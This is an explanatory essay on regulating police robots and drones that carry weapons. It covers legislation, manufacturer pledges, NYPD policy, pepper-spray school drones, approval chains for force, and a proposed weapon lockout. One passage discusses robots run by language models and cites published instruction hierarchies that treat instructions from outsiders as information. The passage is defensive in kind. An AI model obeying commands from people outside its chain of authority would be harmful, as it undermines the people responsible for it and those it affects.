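In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, Assemblywoman Akilah Weber's bill to make it an infraction, the mildest kind of offence, to make, sell or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. Police Magazine (2024) reported that the bill had no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

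Newsom objected that police sometimes use robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed people who have barricaded themselves, either to drive them into the open or to protect officers. He had a point, because a ban on robots with gas doesn't stop officers from firing gas through a window with a launcher. To do that, they may have to come within range of the person's gun, and if the person shoots at them, they may shoot back. A robot can deliver gas to the right room while officers stay behind cover, and its camera may show them a child there before they release the gas.

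The Lubbock siege is probably the best real example. A police sniper shot the man, then a robot released gas, and he crawled out alive. Perhaps he would have come out anyway, or officers could have safely delivered the gas themselves. But if a law is meant to protect the man in the room, it is hard to defend forbidding the robot while permitting the sniper.

Senator Jim Justice makes a wider claim, that armed drones would protect hostages, bystanders and suspects as well as officers. That depends on the drone working. EFF, arguing against such drones in June 2026, warned that provoking an active shooter with a small drone could get bystanders hurt, for example if he fires at it and hits people fleeing behind it. It also noted that the demonstrations it had seen used stationary mannequins. A gunman in a crowded corridor will be moving, and a Taser dart that misses him may hit somebody else.

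The case for using gas at a siege is much stronger than the case for using a Taser drone at a shooting, because police at a siege often have time to look, warn and wait. It is also stronger than the case for letting robots carry less-lethal weapons in general. A pepper-spray robot that police may send only to a barricaded gunman will mostly replace more dangerous options, but one they may send to anyone who won't come out of a house could replace an officer who would have kept talking. Whether remote weapons lead police to use less force overall is a separate question that needs evidence.

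California could have banned armed robots and still let police deliver gas to an armed, barricaded person after a warning, so Newsom's example supports an exception for sieges better than it supports a veto. Weber felt "blindsided" by the late opposition and planned to bring the bill back, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024). No replacement seems to have become law, so California still relies on the local votes that AB 481 requires.

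### Competing bills, and what EFF wants

New York legislators have proposed two very different rules. One, the Responsible Robotics Act, resembles the Massachusetts bill. Its ban on restraining people with robots applies only to civilians, so Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* is partly right to present the act as a ban for civilians that exempts police. But the only uses of armed robots the article lists for officials are bomb disposal and destroying property when they see an imminent threat to life. If the exemption covers only those uses, New York's police would get no general permission to use armed robots against people either.

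The other New York bill would bar police from using weaponized robots or unarmed robots that might injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance. It was in a Senate committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). Almost any robot heavy enough to open a door might injure someone, so the bill could ban the machines that police use to keep officers away from bombs and gunmen. Popular Science also describes a Montana proposal to ban everyone, including police, from putting weapons on robots, and a Rhode Island proposal to ban police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, armed or not. None of these bills had passed when the article appeared.

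In June 2026, EFF called for a rule that covers both drones and ground robots and stops police using either to cause any bodily harm, including by ramming people or using pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. It also wants cities and states not to buy armed models. The Massachusetts bill meets most of these demands. It covers both kinds of machine, bans less-lethal weapons and makes possession a crime, with exceptions for bombs and property. Its main gap is that it doesn't ban ramming people when the ramming doesn't restrain them.

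EFF's demand for a rule on purchases is useful because a department that has spent money on a Taser drone and trained people to fly it will want to use it. Officers at a siege will also think of the equipment they have. But the Dallas police made a weapon out of a robot and explosives that they already owned for other work, so departments also need a rule on how they use their equipment.

In late November EFF moved from warning about armed robots to advising on how to write a ban. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) connects the subject to that month's United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in war and argues that no laws protect Americans from police who use armed drones and robots. This slightly overstates the case, because North Dakota, Virginia and Vermont have drone laws, but it is nearly true of robots on the ground.

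EFF's complete ban would have a real drawback at a siege like Lubbock's. EFF accepts this because it distrusts how police would use the weapons elsewhere. In an earlier article, it argued that remote control does not solve the problem, because police routinely overuse new technology in Black, Latino and immigrant neighbourhoods that they already police heavily. If that is right, an exception for sieges would be safe only if it were narrow and someone outside the police could check each use.

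### What manufacturers have promised

Some companies forbid customers to arm the robots they sell. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people or animals, and Human Rights Watch (2021) found similar measures at Skydio, Paravision and Clearpath Robotics. Boston Dynamics' ban applies to the four-legged robots used by police in New York and Los Angeles, in addition to any city rules.

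Six robotics companies promised in a 2022 open letter that they would not arm their general-purpose robots, according to Mintz. They were Boston Dynamics, Unitree, ANYbotics, Agility Robotics, Open Robotics and Clearpath. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. Remotec, which made the robot that Dallas police used, did not sign the letter.

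A company can enforce a promise like this only against its own customers. It might refuse to repair a robot or to sell the police another one, but it can't prosecute anybody, and it may not learn that officers have taped an explosive charge to a robot's arm until it's in the news. A person injured by the robot would usually have no claim under the company's sales contract with the police, but could sue under the Massachusetts bill.

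Public pressure can also stop a company from developing a weapon, at least for a while. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop school shootings. Its ethics board, a group of outside experts, had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such a drone. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned, including Barry Friedman, who co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*.

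EFF still described the drone as paused in June 2026, and Axon does not appear to be selling one. Axon announced the drone against its ethics board's advice and stopped after a public outcry. The episode shows that an ethics board can embarrass a company but can't overrule it. Axon could start again without anyone's approval, except perhaps the FAA's.

Skydio has already changed its position. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban customers from uses that seem bad to them. EFF, which quoted the remarks, took them to mean that Skydio will not restrict what any of its customers do.

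That goes somewhat beyond what Bry said, since the question was about the military, and it is unclear whether Skydio's terms for police have changed. But his argument has some merit. Voters can't remove a drone company's chief executive, so it is odd for one to decide what weapons an American police force may use. For the same reason, the public can't rely on Bry to keep weapons off police drones, and elected officials have to make the decision. Skydio supplies drones to many of the departments that send them to emergency calls. If it dropped its restrictions, a state with no weapon rule would lose one of the few barriers to police arming drones they already own.

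A law can change too, as North Dakota's bill did before it passed, but legislators have to change it in public. A law also binds every manufacturer, whereas a company that keeps its pledge may lose police contracts to one that never signed. This may be part of why Boston Dynamics helped develop the Massachusetts legislation, which it said would protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market". The company has kept lobbying for a ban, most recently at the State House the day before the Senate's vote in July 2026, even though its terms of sale already forbid customers to arm its robots.

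## Who may give a police robot its orders

After lawmakers decide what a police robot may carry, someone at the scene must still decide whether to send it in. In New York City, a specialist supervisor makes that decision and a trained officer drives the robot. At three Florida schools chosen to test drones that carry pepper spray, employees of a private company fly the drones remotely from Texas, and published accounts disagree about who approves the use of the spray.

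### How an order reaches the robot in New York

The NYPD's policy of February 2026 covers the four-legged Digidog and two lighter tracked robots, PackBot and Avatar. If the siege at the flat were in Queens and the incident commander wanted to know whether the missing neighbour was inside, officers would ask for help from the Emergency Services Unit, which handles sieges and rescues, or from the Technical Assistance Response Unit. A supervisor from one of those units would decide whether a robot was appropriate. The operator must be a trained member of the department who stays at the scene, keeps continuous control of the robot and is responsible for checking its surroundings. The police don't ask a judge first because, they say, they only use these robots in emergencies.

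The operator turns the commander's question into movements. She uses a tablet to steer the robot up the stairs, line up the arm and close the gripper on the door handle. The tablet sends each command over an encrypted radio link, without the reasons for it. The control software requires a login, which confirms that the user has access to the robot, but not that a supervisor approved this job or that the commander wanted this door opened rather than the one across the hall.

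Officers log some of that, including the date, time, place and purpose, the operator and the person who authorised the robot. A public log like that would have shown who sent the robot to the motel window in Lubbock, though perhaps not who decided to drive it onto the man. The NYPD keeps no video or sound from its robots, which protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter. But if a robot hurt someone, investigators could find out who was driving and might still have to rely on the operator's account of what she saw.

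The policy forbids using the robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or to immobilise a vehicle or a suspect. The ban on immobilising a suspect would rule out what the operator did in Lubbock. The robots carry no weapons, and a separate list of prohibitions bans using one as a weapon or deliberately hurting someone with an attachment. An officer who misuses a robot faces discipline and possibly prosecution.

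Vendors have no say in when the police send a robot. Their staff may access the software to maintain it or deal with a failure, but only as far as the job requires, a practice known as "least privilege". Even this access gives them some power over the robot, because someone who can change the control software may be able to change what the robot does when an officer moves the joystick.

The policy doesn't cover disagreements between these people. The specialist supervisor decides whether to use a robot, but the policy doesn't specify whether the incident commander can overrule her, or who chooses the robot's next move once it is inside the flat. The senior officer will normally decide. That works as long as the senior officer also has the best information, but when police use a robot in a siege, the operator often has it.

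### A tool that obeys its operator

New York's policy treats the robot as a tool. It follows the commands of its authenticated operator, someone whose login the software has checked, and people are responsible for the result. The advantage is that everyone knows how the robot will behave. An officer who presses "stop" doesn't have to wonder whether the software will override her, and a department can't blame the robot for a decision that only a person could have made.

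The best objection to complete obedience is that it removes a check police forces have always had. A commander who orders a squad to beat a prisoner needs several people to go along with it, and any of them might refuse or report it afterwards. With a robot, the commander needs only one willing operator, or one for every four drones if a pilot can supervise that many. Requiring a login doesn't help much, because the most dangerous order may come from someone authorized to log in.

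### A machine with some of the rules built in

On another view, authority comes in layers. The law overrides department policy, and department policy overrides the commander. Designers build some of those limits into the robot so that it rejects certain commands no matter who sends them. Skydio's altitude limits are a modest example. A more ambitious one would be a lockout that keeps a weapon from firing until someone has recorded an approval.

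This works well when a rule depends on something the software can check, such as a drone's height, the role attached to a login or whether anyone has fitted a weapon. It works badly for most of the law on force, because no sensor can measure whether a threat is imminent in the sense California requires, or whether a reasonable officer would have waited. A cautiously written rule may stop the robot in the hallway while a hostage is bleeding, and a loosely written one will hardly ever block an order. Either way, a programmer's reading of the law on force would apply at every siege, including ones the company never imagined.

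An emergency override would deal with some of this. A commander bent on breaking the rules could use it too, but he would at least have to do so deliberately and leave a record. The sensible approach is to build in the rules that have yes-or-no answers and leave the rest to people. A city that has banned weapons on robots, for example, could buy machines whose software won't operate a weapon, though officers could still tape a bomb to the arm.

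### A maker that keeps a say

A manufacturer can go beyond its terms of sale and build in limits that customers can't remove, or keep the power to disable a robot after selling it. The main argument for this is that so few legislatures have acted. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on any law. A company that supplies hundreds of police forces could impose a limit on all of them at once.

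EFF is right that this is a reason for legislators to act, not least because the company's staff aren't at the scene. A company that could switch off a robot that police have turned on protesters could also switch one off in the middle of a rescue because of an unpaid bill. A government could also pressure the company to use the switch, and unauthorized people may try to exploit the remote access.

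Built-in limits are much easier to defend than a live switch in the manufacturer's hands. Police can learn what the limits are before buying a robot, then test them and plan around them. They can't plan around a decision that an executive hasn't made yet. Whatever the contract calls it, the power to rewrite a robot's limits overnight through an update is close to a live switch.

### When the orders conflict or stop

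Suppose the commander tells the operator to drive the robot into the bedroom. The operator can see on her screen that the man has put his gun down and that a child is standing behind the door. If the robot is simply a tool, the disagreement is between two officers, and the commander's rank decides it. But New York makes the operator responsible for safety around the robot, which gives her good grounds to stop it before it hits the child. A reasonable rule would let anyone with a clear view of the danger stop the robot, but let only the commander restart it, after hearing why it was stopped. The man might use the pause to pick up his gun, so the operator has to tell the commander at once what she has seen. Approving the use of a weapon is a separate decision from stopping or restarting the robot.

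Police forces sometimes borrow robots, as in Lubbock, where the robot came from a regional bomb squad. New York's policy allows only the department's own trained personnel to use its robots, so a neighbouring force would have to borrow the operator as well. This ensures that the operator is trained, but she would then take instructions from both the commander at the scene and her own department. The borrowing force should choose the task, because its commander is running the siege, but the lender's bans should still apply. Otherwise a department could avoid its own rules by lending its robot to a force that has none.

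Limits in a robot's software would still apply when one department lends it to another. If the lender's rules are only on paper, they hold only if its operator goes with the robot and is willing to refuse orders that break them, even from a commander she has never met. A department that lends a robot without an operator should at least give the borrower a separate login, so that the records show which department was in control.

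When a police robot loses its link to the operator, nobody is giving it orders, so someone must have decided beforehand what it will do. That person is often an engineer at the manufacturer, which even people who think manufacturers should have no say in police work have to accept. Skydio's drones fly home. According to the NYPD's policy, a robot that loses its signal may fall over but would mostly stay where it was. Stopping or going home is usually fine for a robot that only carries a camera, although one that stops in a doorway may block the way out. An armed robot's weapon should become unusable until the operator has the picture back, because her last command may have made sense only for the room as it was ten seconds earlier.

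### When a stranger speaks to the robot

A bystander might shout at the robot to stop, or the suspect might shout at it to leave, but neither has the authority to command it. This causes little confusion with a remotely controlled robot, because the operator hears them through the microphone and decides how to respond. She should often do what they ask, because a bystander who yells "stop" may have seen that the robot is about to crush someone's foot.

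A robot that runs on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be harder to manage because it can take instructions in ordinary speech, so software has to work out which of the people talking to it should be obeyed. The companies that make these models have published rules on a similar problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, sets out a chain of command: OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the business that built the product, then those from the user. Instructions that appear in a document, a web page or an image have no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out much the same order and directs the model to treat instructions from anyone outside that order as information.

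Under these rules, a suspect shouting through a door would rightly count as a source of information. But the company that built the robot might well rank above the police department that bought it. A police force that wanted its own policy to come first would have to settle this in the contract, since neither document sets out which police officer outranks another. The ranking helps only if the software can tell who is speaking, and it may not be able to in a stairwell with an officer, a suspect and a loud television. A login on a tablet is much better evidence of identity than a voice.

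The same companies restrict weapons and some kinds of policing. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to use its services to develop, procure or use weapons, or to identify people biometrically in public in real time for law enforcement. Anthropic's usage policy bars the design and production of weapons. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would prohibit using its models to run a robot armed with pepper spray. But these policies are terms of service, and they have the same weaknesses as Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots.

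### Unlawful orders and the duty to intervene

Human officers aren't supposed to obey every order. The UN's Basic Principles on the use of force by police require governments to protect officers from punishment if they refuse an order to use force that would violate the principles. An officer who obeys an order that leads to death or serious injury can't use it as a defence if she knew it was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. The superior who gave the order is also responsible.

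American officers can also be liable for standing by while a colleague uses excessive force. Federal courts have long held that an officer who sees this happening and has a realistic chance to stop it must try. In February 2022 a federal jury convicted two former Minneapolis officers, Tou Thao and J. Alexander Kueng, of failing to intervene while Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd. California requires every police department to have a policy that officers must intercede when "present and observing" force that is clearly beyond what is necessary.

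It is debatable whether a drone pilot across the city is "present" when she watches a beating on her screen. The rule's purpose suggests she should count, at least to the extent that she can act. She can't pull a colleague off a suspect, but she can radio a supervisor or speak through the drone's loudspeaker. When her own robot is involved, she has a better chance of preventing harm than almost any officer in a struggle, because she can usually stop the robot. If a commander orders her to drive it onto a man who has surrendered, she has to refuse.

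A police robot has no duty to refuse unlawful orders and couldn't do so. It would follow a command to drive onto a man who had surrendered just as it would follow one to drive into an empty room. This is a serious problem if the robot is treated purely as a tool, because every safeguard then depends on the operator, who may be a junior officer taking orders from the most senior person at the scene. To refuse in Dallas, the two officers at the controls would have had to defy their chief. A department that wants operators to refuse unlawful orders should say so in its robot policy, promise not to punish them for refusing, and have them record the order and their reason.

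Building the refusal into the robot would catch only the most obvious cases, such as a command to operate a weapon in a state that bans weapons on robots. It also seems unwise to build robots that physically intervene against officers, since a machine could then use force on police whenever its software classified their conduct as excessive. A robot that saved its video and alerted a supervisor would provide much of the same benefit with much less risk. New York's robots can't do this because they save nothing.

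### Campus Guardian Angel's school drones

Nearly everything above assumes that the person at the controls is a police officer. At Deltona High School, north of Orlando, the pilot would work for Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells its drones under the name Campus Guardian Angel. The company keeps small drones in boxes around a school to confront anyone who starts shooting. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported plans for 39 drones at Deltona, which has about 1,700 students.

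The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper spray, and the pilots can also ram people with them. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, compared the impact at 50 or 60 miles an hour to being hit with a baseball bat (Prieur, 2025, *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*). The drones are armed robots, but they may reach an attacker before any police officer is in charge.

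A teacher can ask for a drone, but the company sends it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) describes teachers activating the drones with an app or a panic button, but according to Blad, the button alerts the pilots in Austin. The company's staff can then investigate and call the emergency services while they activate the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*. Marston said in 2025 that his staff would also be able to look through a school's own cameras to check that a threat was real (Magill, 2025, *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*). They would have little time to do this, because the company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate or at least weaken him within 60, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops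 $1M* (2026).

Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes a response team of 11, including four drone pilots. A commander tells the pilots where the attacker is, while someone else tracks him. Another member watches the cameras and picks the best views to share with police, and others talk to teachers, students and parents. Several of the pilots come from professional drone racing, and other staff come from the military and police tactical teams. Curtis Lavarello, a school safety consultant, told the Inquirer he worried that the pilots might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker.

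Published reports give at least three answers on who approves force. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn school district officer may authorise any force against an attacker. According to Facilities Dive, a company commander makes engagement decisions. DroneXL (2026) wrote that a trained operator decides when to talk, spray or strike, and praised the company for keeping a person accountable for each action.

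The accounts may describe different steps of one procedure, or a procedure that changed. In April 2025 Marston told Magill that his lawyers were still working out when the company would use what he called "effects", and who would take responsibility for them. He mentioned the licensing rules for private security guards and said that some of his staff had been sworn police officers. But having been an officer doesn't give a person police powers, least of all in another state. The company does not appear to have published a rule that settles the matter.

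If the Washington Times is right, the company's timetable looks optimistic. Someone has to reach the officer, explain what the camera shows and get an answer in the few seconds before the drone arrives, while the officer may be running towards the gunfire. Matt Dubnik, the Georgia legislator who pushed for that state's trial, told the Inquirer that it would include schools with no officer on campus. At those schools, the approving officer would have to be somewhere else, perhaps watching the same video as the pilots.

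If the company's commander or pilot decides, a private employee in Texas will be using force on someone in Florida, quite possibly a student. This could be lawful, since civilians may generally use reasonable force to protect other people. A pilot who rams a gunman with a drone in a school corridor would have a strong defence. The defence is less certain in milder cases, which the company doesn't rule out. Marston said the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife.

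Florida already allows some people who aren't police to use force in schools. Certified "school guardians" may act as law enforcement, but only as far as necessary to prevent or stop an attack. Sheriffs must arrange their training where a school board has adopted the programme. It would be odd to hold guardians to stricter rules than a pilot a thousand miles away who can do some of the same things. Nobody seems to have explained publicly whether the pilots need comparable certification or training.

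Schools have some control over the weapons. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, says Tasers and pellet guns were reportedly discussed as additions, but the school refused them because the wrong person might get hurt. A school that can refuse a weapon could also insist on a written rule about who may fire the ones it accepts.

It is also unclear who is in charge once the police arrive. Facilities Dive reports that officers can watch the video and coordinate with the company's commander, and WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* adds that local police will train to work alongside the drones, but coordinating does not mean police can give the drones orders. Officers entering a corridor need to know that the drones in it will stop when they say so, and the police incident commander should be able to ground them with one call. Isaacs and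 colleagues warn that people who share a decision from a distance may each feel less responsible for it, which is a danger when a company commander, a school officer and a police commander are all involved. They accept that a group might instead be calmer than one frightened officer, and that nobody has studied this enough.

The drones don't seem to have faced a real attack yet. Florida students returned in August to schools with drones on campus, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026), and the state has approved another $564,500 for a second year. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described Deltona as the first school to try them.

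Georgia's trial has taken longer to set up. The state chose five schools in May, but one withdrew and another replaced it. WABE reported that the others were still deciding whether to take part, and the Inquirer found in late July that the list still wasn't final. The money lasts until June 2027, and it is uncertain whether any Georgia school has working drones.

The University of Florida is working with the company on a study of how much faster drones can reach an attacker than officers can, News4JAX reported. Florida also plans to measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The researchers could easily add a drill to time how long the pilots take to get permission to use the spray and record who gives it.

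## Who must approve each use of force, and when

Police already need approval before they use some weapons. In Minneapolis, an officer who sees a man about to stab someone can fire a foam round at him without approval, but normally needs a senior commander's approval to put tear gas into his flat. Few departments have written approval rules for robots, so rules like these are the best available guide to who should approve force by a robot.

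### What each approver adds

The quickest rule is to let the operator decide alone. At the flat, she already has the live video and the controls. But she is also steering, listening for the man's voice and trying not to jam the robot's arm in the door frame, and nobody checks whether she has mistaken a television remote for a gun.

A supervisor at the scene can watch the operator's video without having to drive the robot. He may also know things that she doesn't, such as that the negotiator is making progress. But after spending the same six hours in the cold stairwell, he may want the siege to end as much as she does.

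A department can also require two people to agree, but this catches mistakes only if the second person assesses the situation independently and is free to refuse. The Oakland Police Department's *Explosive Breaching* (2022), a policy on blowing open doors and walls, is a good model. The commander must authorise officers to bring explosives to an operation, and at least two trained members of the breaching unit must be present. The officer who places the charge, called the breacher, briefs the commander beforehand. If the breacher thinks the explosion would put the team in unnecessary danger, it doesn't go ahead, even if the commander wants it to. A robot operator should have the same veto, and should also be able to use it when the force would endanger the people inside.

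The public can hold a chief or deputy chief responsible more easily than a commander at the scene, as Dallas showed, and the chief hasn't been working there all night. But someone must first reach the chief and explain the situation. San Francisco's short-lived clause on lethal robots would have required this step every time.

A judge is the only approver on this list from outside the police. Isaacs and colleagues would require a warrant before police operate a robot inside someone's home without consent. A judge can use written facts to decide whether to allow entry, but she can't know hours ahead whether a man will be about to shoot someone. It might be worth having police ask a judge to review a plan to use gas in an overnight siege, but someone at the scene would still have to decide whether the reasons for using it held when the time came.

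### How police approve the weapons they have now

Under the Minneapolis Police Department's *5-307* (2026), its policy on foam and bean-bag rounds, who must approve a shot depends on the reason for firing. An officer can decide alone if she needs to prevent imminent, substantial injury to someone. She can also do so if she reasonably suspects the target of a listed crime, such as homicide or kidnapping, and nothing milder would bring him under control. If the shot is only meant to give the tactical team an advantage in an arrest, one of that team's supervisors must approve it, and only if there is no reasonable alternative. A supervisor can also approve a round through a window so that officers can send in a drone or a scouting robot.

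The Minneapolis Police Department's *5-313* (2026) requires a higher-ranking approver for gas than for foam rounds. Only the tactical team may use gas, and the approver must normally be the team's commander, the head of special operations or someone ranked deputy chief or above. Officers can skip this approval to save a life. The higher rank makes sense because gas reaches everyone in the room, not just one person as a foam round does.

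The strictest rule covers crowds. The Minneapolis Police Department's *7-805* lets only the chief approve crowd-control weapons, or a deputy chief if the chief is unavailable. Whoever gives approval does so over the radio where possible, and the police report must name that person. The Star Tribune traced this restriction to an agreement with the state after the riots that followed George Floyd's death. An officer may still fire an impact round without approval at a particular person who is about to hurt someone, but this exception doesn't cover gas, smoke or flash-bangs. After an officer uses the exception, the officer's commander must email the chief and internal affairs before the end of the shift.

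In other places, a lower-ranking officer can give approval. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, *Use of Less Lethal Force* (2004, last updated in 2025) allows the supervisor at the scene or the executive in charge of the station to authorise gas to stop a disturbance.

Washington State, by contrast, involved politicians in decisions about tear gas. The Washington State Legislature's *Use of tear gas* allows the gas only against riots, barricaded people and hostage-takers, and only after a supervising officer determines that the circumstances warrant it and that officers have exhausted the alternatives. For most riots, the law also required approval from the highest elected official in the area. That official is the mayor in a city and the governor for the State Patrol, according to My Edmonds News' *WA Supreme Court strikes down restrictions on sheriffs’ use of tear gas* (2023).

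Sheriffs from seven counties sued, and in September 2023 the Washington Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that voters elect a sheriff partly to put down riots, so legislators can't let a different official decide which lawful force to use. The ruling covers only sheriffs in counties without their own charter, but a state that wanted an elected official to approve force by robots could face the same objection from its sheriffs. The statute also leaves out pepper spray, so under that law the robot at the flat wouldn't need anyone's approval to use it.

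The American rules mostly give the decision to higher-ranking officers as weapons affect more people. In England and Wales, by contrast, the officer holding the gun normally decides whether to fire, according to *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police there. A commander may authorise a shot in only two situations. One is a hostage siege where shooting is absolutely necessary to save a life. The other is when the commander knows something decisive about an immediate threat but can't pass it on, because there is no time or the source is secret.

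Even then, the commander authorises the shot but does not order it. The officer must weigh that authorisation against what she can see. Afterwards, the commander is accountable for authorising the shot, and the officer is accountable for how she responded.

This arrangement assumes that the officer with the gun usually has the best view. That is less true with a robot, because the commander can watch the same video as the operator. The case for requiring a second person's approval is therefore stronger for a robot's weapon than for an officer's pistol. The division of responsibility still works well for robots. An operator who gets approval, then sees the man drop his gun and sprays him anyway, should have to explain herself.

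### When approval comes early, and when it runs out

A department can approve some things long before a siege, including which robots may carry spray, who may operate them and what kinds of emergency justify bringing one. The College of Policing's *Issue and carriage of firearms* (2013) makes a similar distinction between standing and specific authority to carry guns.

Sending a weapon to the scene is a further decision, and it needs far less evidence than using the weapon does. Under the College of Policing's *Deployment of authorised firearms officers (AFOs)* (2013), a commander can send armed officers if there is "reason to suppose" that they may have to protect someone from a dangerous person. Sending an armed robot and using its weapon likewise need separate approval, so a commander who agrees to send a robot upstairs with spray on board has not yet approved using the spray.

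Approving force in advance, on a condition, would save time but can lead the operator to use force on someone who is surrendering. Suppose the commander tells the operator to spray the man if he comes to the door with the gun. The man might come to the door holding the gun by its barrel because he wants to hand it over. He would have met the condition, but spraying him would be a terrible mistake. The College of Policing calls this kind of advance approval inappropriate for police shootings because officers may misread a complicated condition and kill someone unnecessarily.

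Approval for a single act can also become outdated. At the flat, the commander might approve the spray because the man is aiming through the wall at the family next door. If the man then puts the gun down, walks into another room or calls out that he is surrendering, that reason no longer applies and the approval should lapse. It should also lapse if somebody else appears on the video, the picture cuts out or a new commander takes over. English and Welsh commanders already have to review armed deployments regularly, particularly when they get new intelligence, and record the reasons for their decisions.

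Each approval should also cover only one use of force. In Minneapolis, officers must justify each impact round separately, since the first may have been enough. Whoever approves the spray should look at the man again before approving a second burst, even if that takes only a moment.

### Four conditions for arming a robot

Isaacs and colleagues would rather police robots stayed unarmed, but they propose four conditions for places that arm them anyway.

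The first is a strong duty to de-escalate, but it is hard to prove that officers met it. A department could let supervisors check this by asking what the officers offered the man, how long they gave him to answer and why they couldn't wait longer. "He had started shooting at the flat next door" would be a good reason not to wait, and "he wouldn't come out" would be a poor one.

Under the second condition, proposed more tentatively, police could use a robot's weapon only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. For example, an officer facing an armed man often can't use a Taser because she would have to get too close, so she may shoot him instead. A robot can get close enough to use the Taser in her place.

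Police can nearly always say afterwards that they would otherwise have shot the person. To prevent this, the approver should have to write down the facts that made lethal force lawful at that moment. Using lethal force against a man sitting quietly behind a locked door with a gun would usually not meet this condition, so the condition is much narrower than the exception for barricaded people that Governor Newsom defended in California. It would also stop police from using a robot to deliver a lethal charge, even if nothing else could stop a man who was killing a family.

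Under the third condition, the department would write new guidelines on force by robots, and a lockout would block the weapon until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it complied with the guidelines. The fourth is an independent, public review of every use of force by a robot, including nonfatal ones. Oakland's policy on explosive breaching has a weaker version of this review. The commander reports to the police chief within 30 days, and the department's annual report includes a summary, but the review isn't independent because the chief is the commander's boss.

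The last two conditions depend on each other. A supervisor who knows that outside reviewers will compare his certificate with the video has a reason to look at the screen before he signs. The reviewers can do little without the records that a lockout creates.

### From the request to the log

Isaacs and colleagues discuss the lockout in a single sentence. No police force seems to have published a design for one, though a design isn't hard to sketch.

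A lock on the robot itself would disable its spray before it arrived at the flat, so officers couldn't bypass the lock by switching tablets. The operator could still drive the robot and use it to look and talk. When she thought she needed the spray, she would press a request button and say who the target was and why. The software would send her request to the supervisor's own device, with the live video and a recording of the past minute.

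The supervisor would log in under his own name and state who is in danger, what the officers have tried, whether anyone has warned the man, and who else is in the room. If he approved, the weapon would unlock for one burst of spray within, say, the next 30 seconds. The operator would still have to press the trigger, and she could choose not to. The weapon would lock again after the burst, when the time ran out, if the video dropped, or if either of them cancelled.

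The software would log the request, the answers, both names, the time of each step and the video. It should also log refusals, and send a copy of the log directly to the independent reviewers so that nobody in the department can alter it first.

These steps ensure only that somebody has approved. The software can check the supervisor's login, but not whether the neighbour is in the bedroom. If the supervisor answers that nobody else is in the flat without having looked, the lock still opens. His certificate is valuable mainly because it is a signed statement that reviewers can be expected to test later.

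The harder design choice is whether to include an emergency override. Isaacs and colleagues don't mention one, while the Minneapolis rules on gas and impact rounds both let officers act without approval to save a life. Without an override, an operator could be unable to stop a murder because her supervisor's device had run out of battery. But if the override is a button on her screen, she may get used to pressing it. A reasonable compromise is to allow an override only when someone's life is in immediate danger, alert the supervisor as soon as she uses it and send every case to the reviewers. The lockout isn't working if operators override it most times they use the weapon.

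### Fourteen seconds at the flat

The downside of requiring approval depends on how long approval takes. The table below gives invented times, in seconds, for three rules at the flat. In the middle column, the supervisor is standing near the operator but isn't watching her screen when the threat begins.

| Step (invented times) | Operator alone | Supervisor nearby | Chief across the city |
|---|---|---|---|
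| Recognise the threat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reach the approver | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Show the video and explain | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Decide | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Use the spray | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 85 |

Suppose the man has been shooting through the wall at the family next door and stops to reload. He will be ready to fire again ten seconds after the operator sees him reach for the bullets. This example generously assumes that the spray would stop him. An operator acting alone can spray him four seconds before he is ready, but if she has to wait for her supervisor's approval, she will be four seconds too late, and someone next door may die. Getting the chief's approval would take even longer.

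Now suppose the operator sees a figure come out of the bedroom, pointing a dark object down the hall. After nine seconds the figure turns towards the light. It is the missing neighbour, who has a serious lung condition, and she is holding her phone. An operator acting alone would have sprayed her three seconds earlier. If a supervisor has to approve the spray, he is still deciding when she turns, so he sees the phone and refuses. The eight-second delay that led to a death next door may save her life.

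Mistakes like this are realistic. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista reporting a man waving a gun. A drone operator looked more closely, saw that the object was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way.

The table also suggests a partial solution. Five seconds of the supervisor's delay come from reaching him and explaining what is on the screen. If he had been watching beside the operator from the start, the spray would come after nine seconds, just before the man could fire again and only three seconds later than with no approver. This arrangement might not help the neighbour, because the supervisor would have decided two seconds before she turned around. He would save her only if he noticed something the operator had missed or insisted on a better look. Even so, a department that wants a second opinion without a dangerous delay should have the approver watching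 the video before anything happens.

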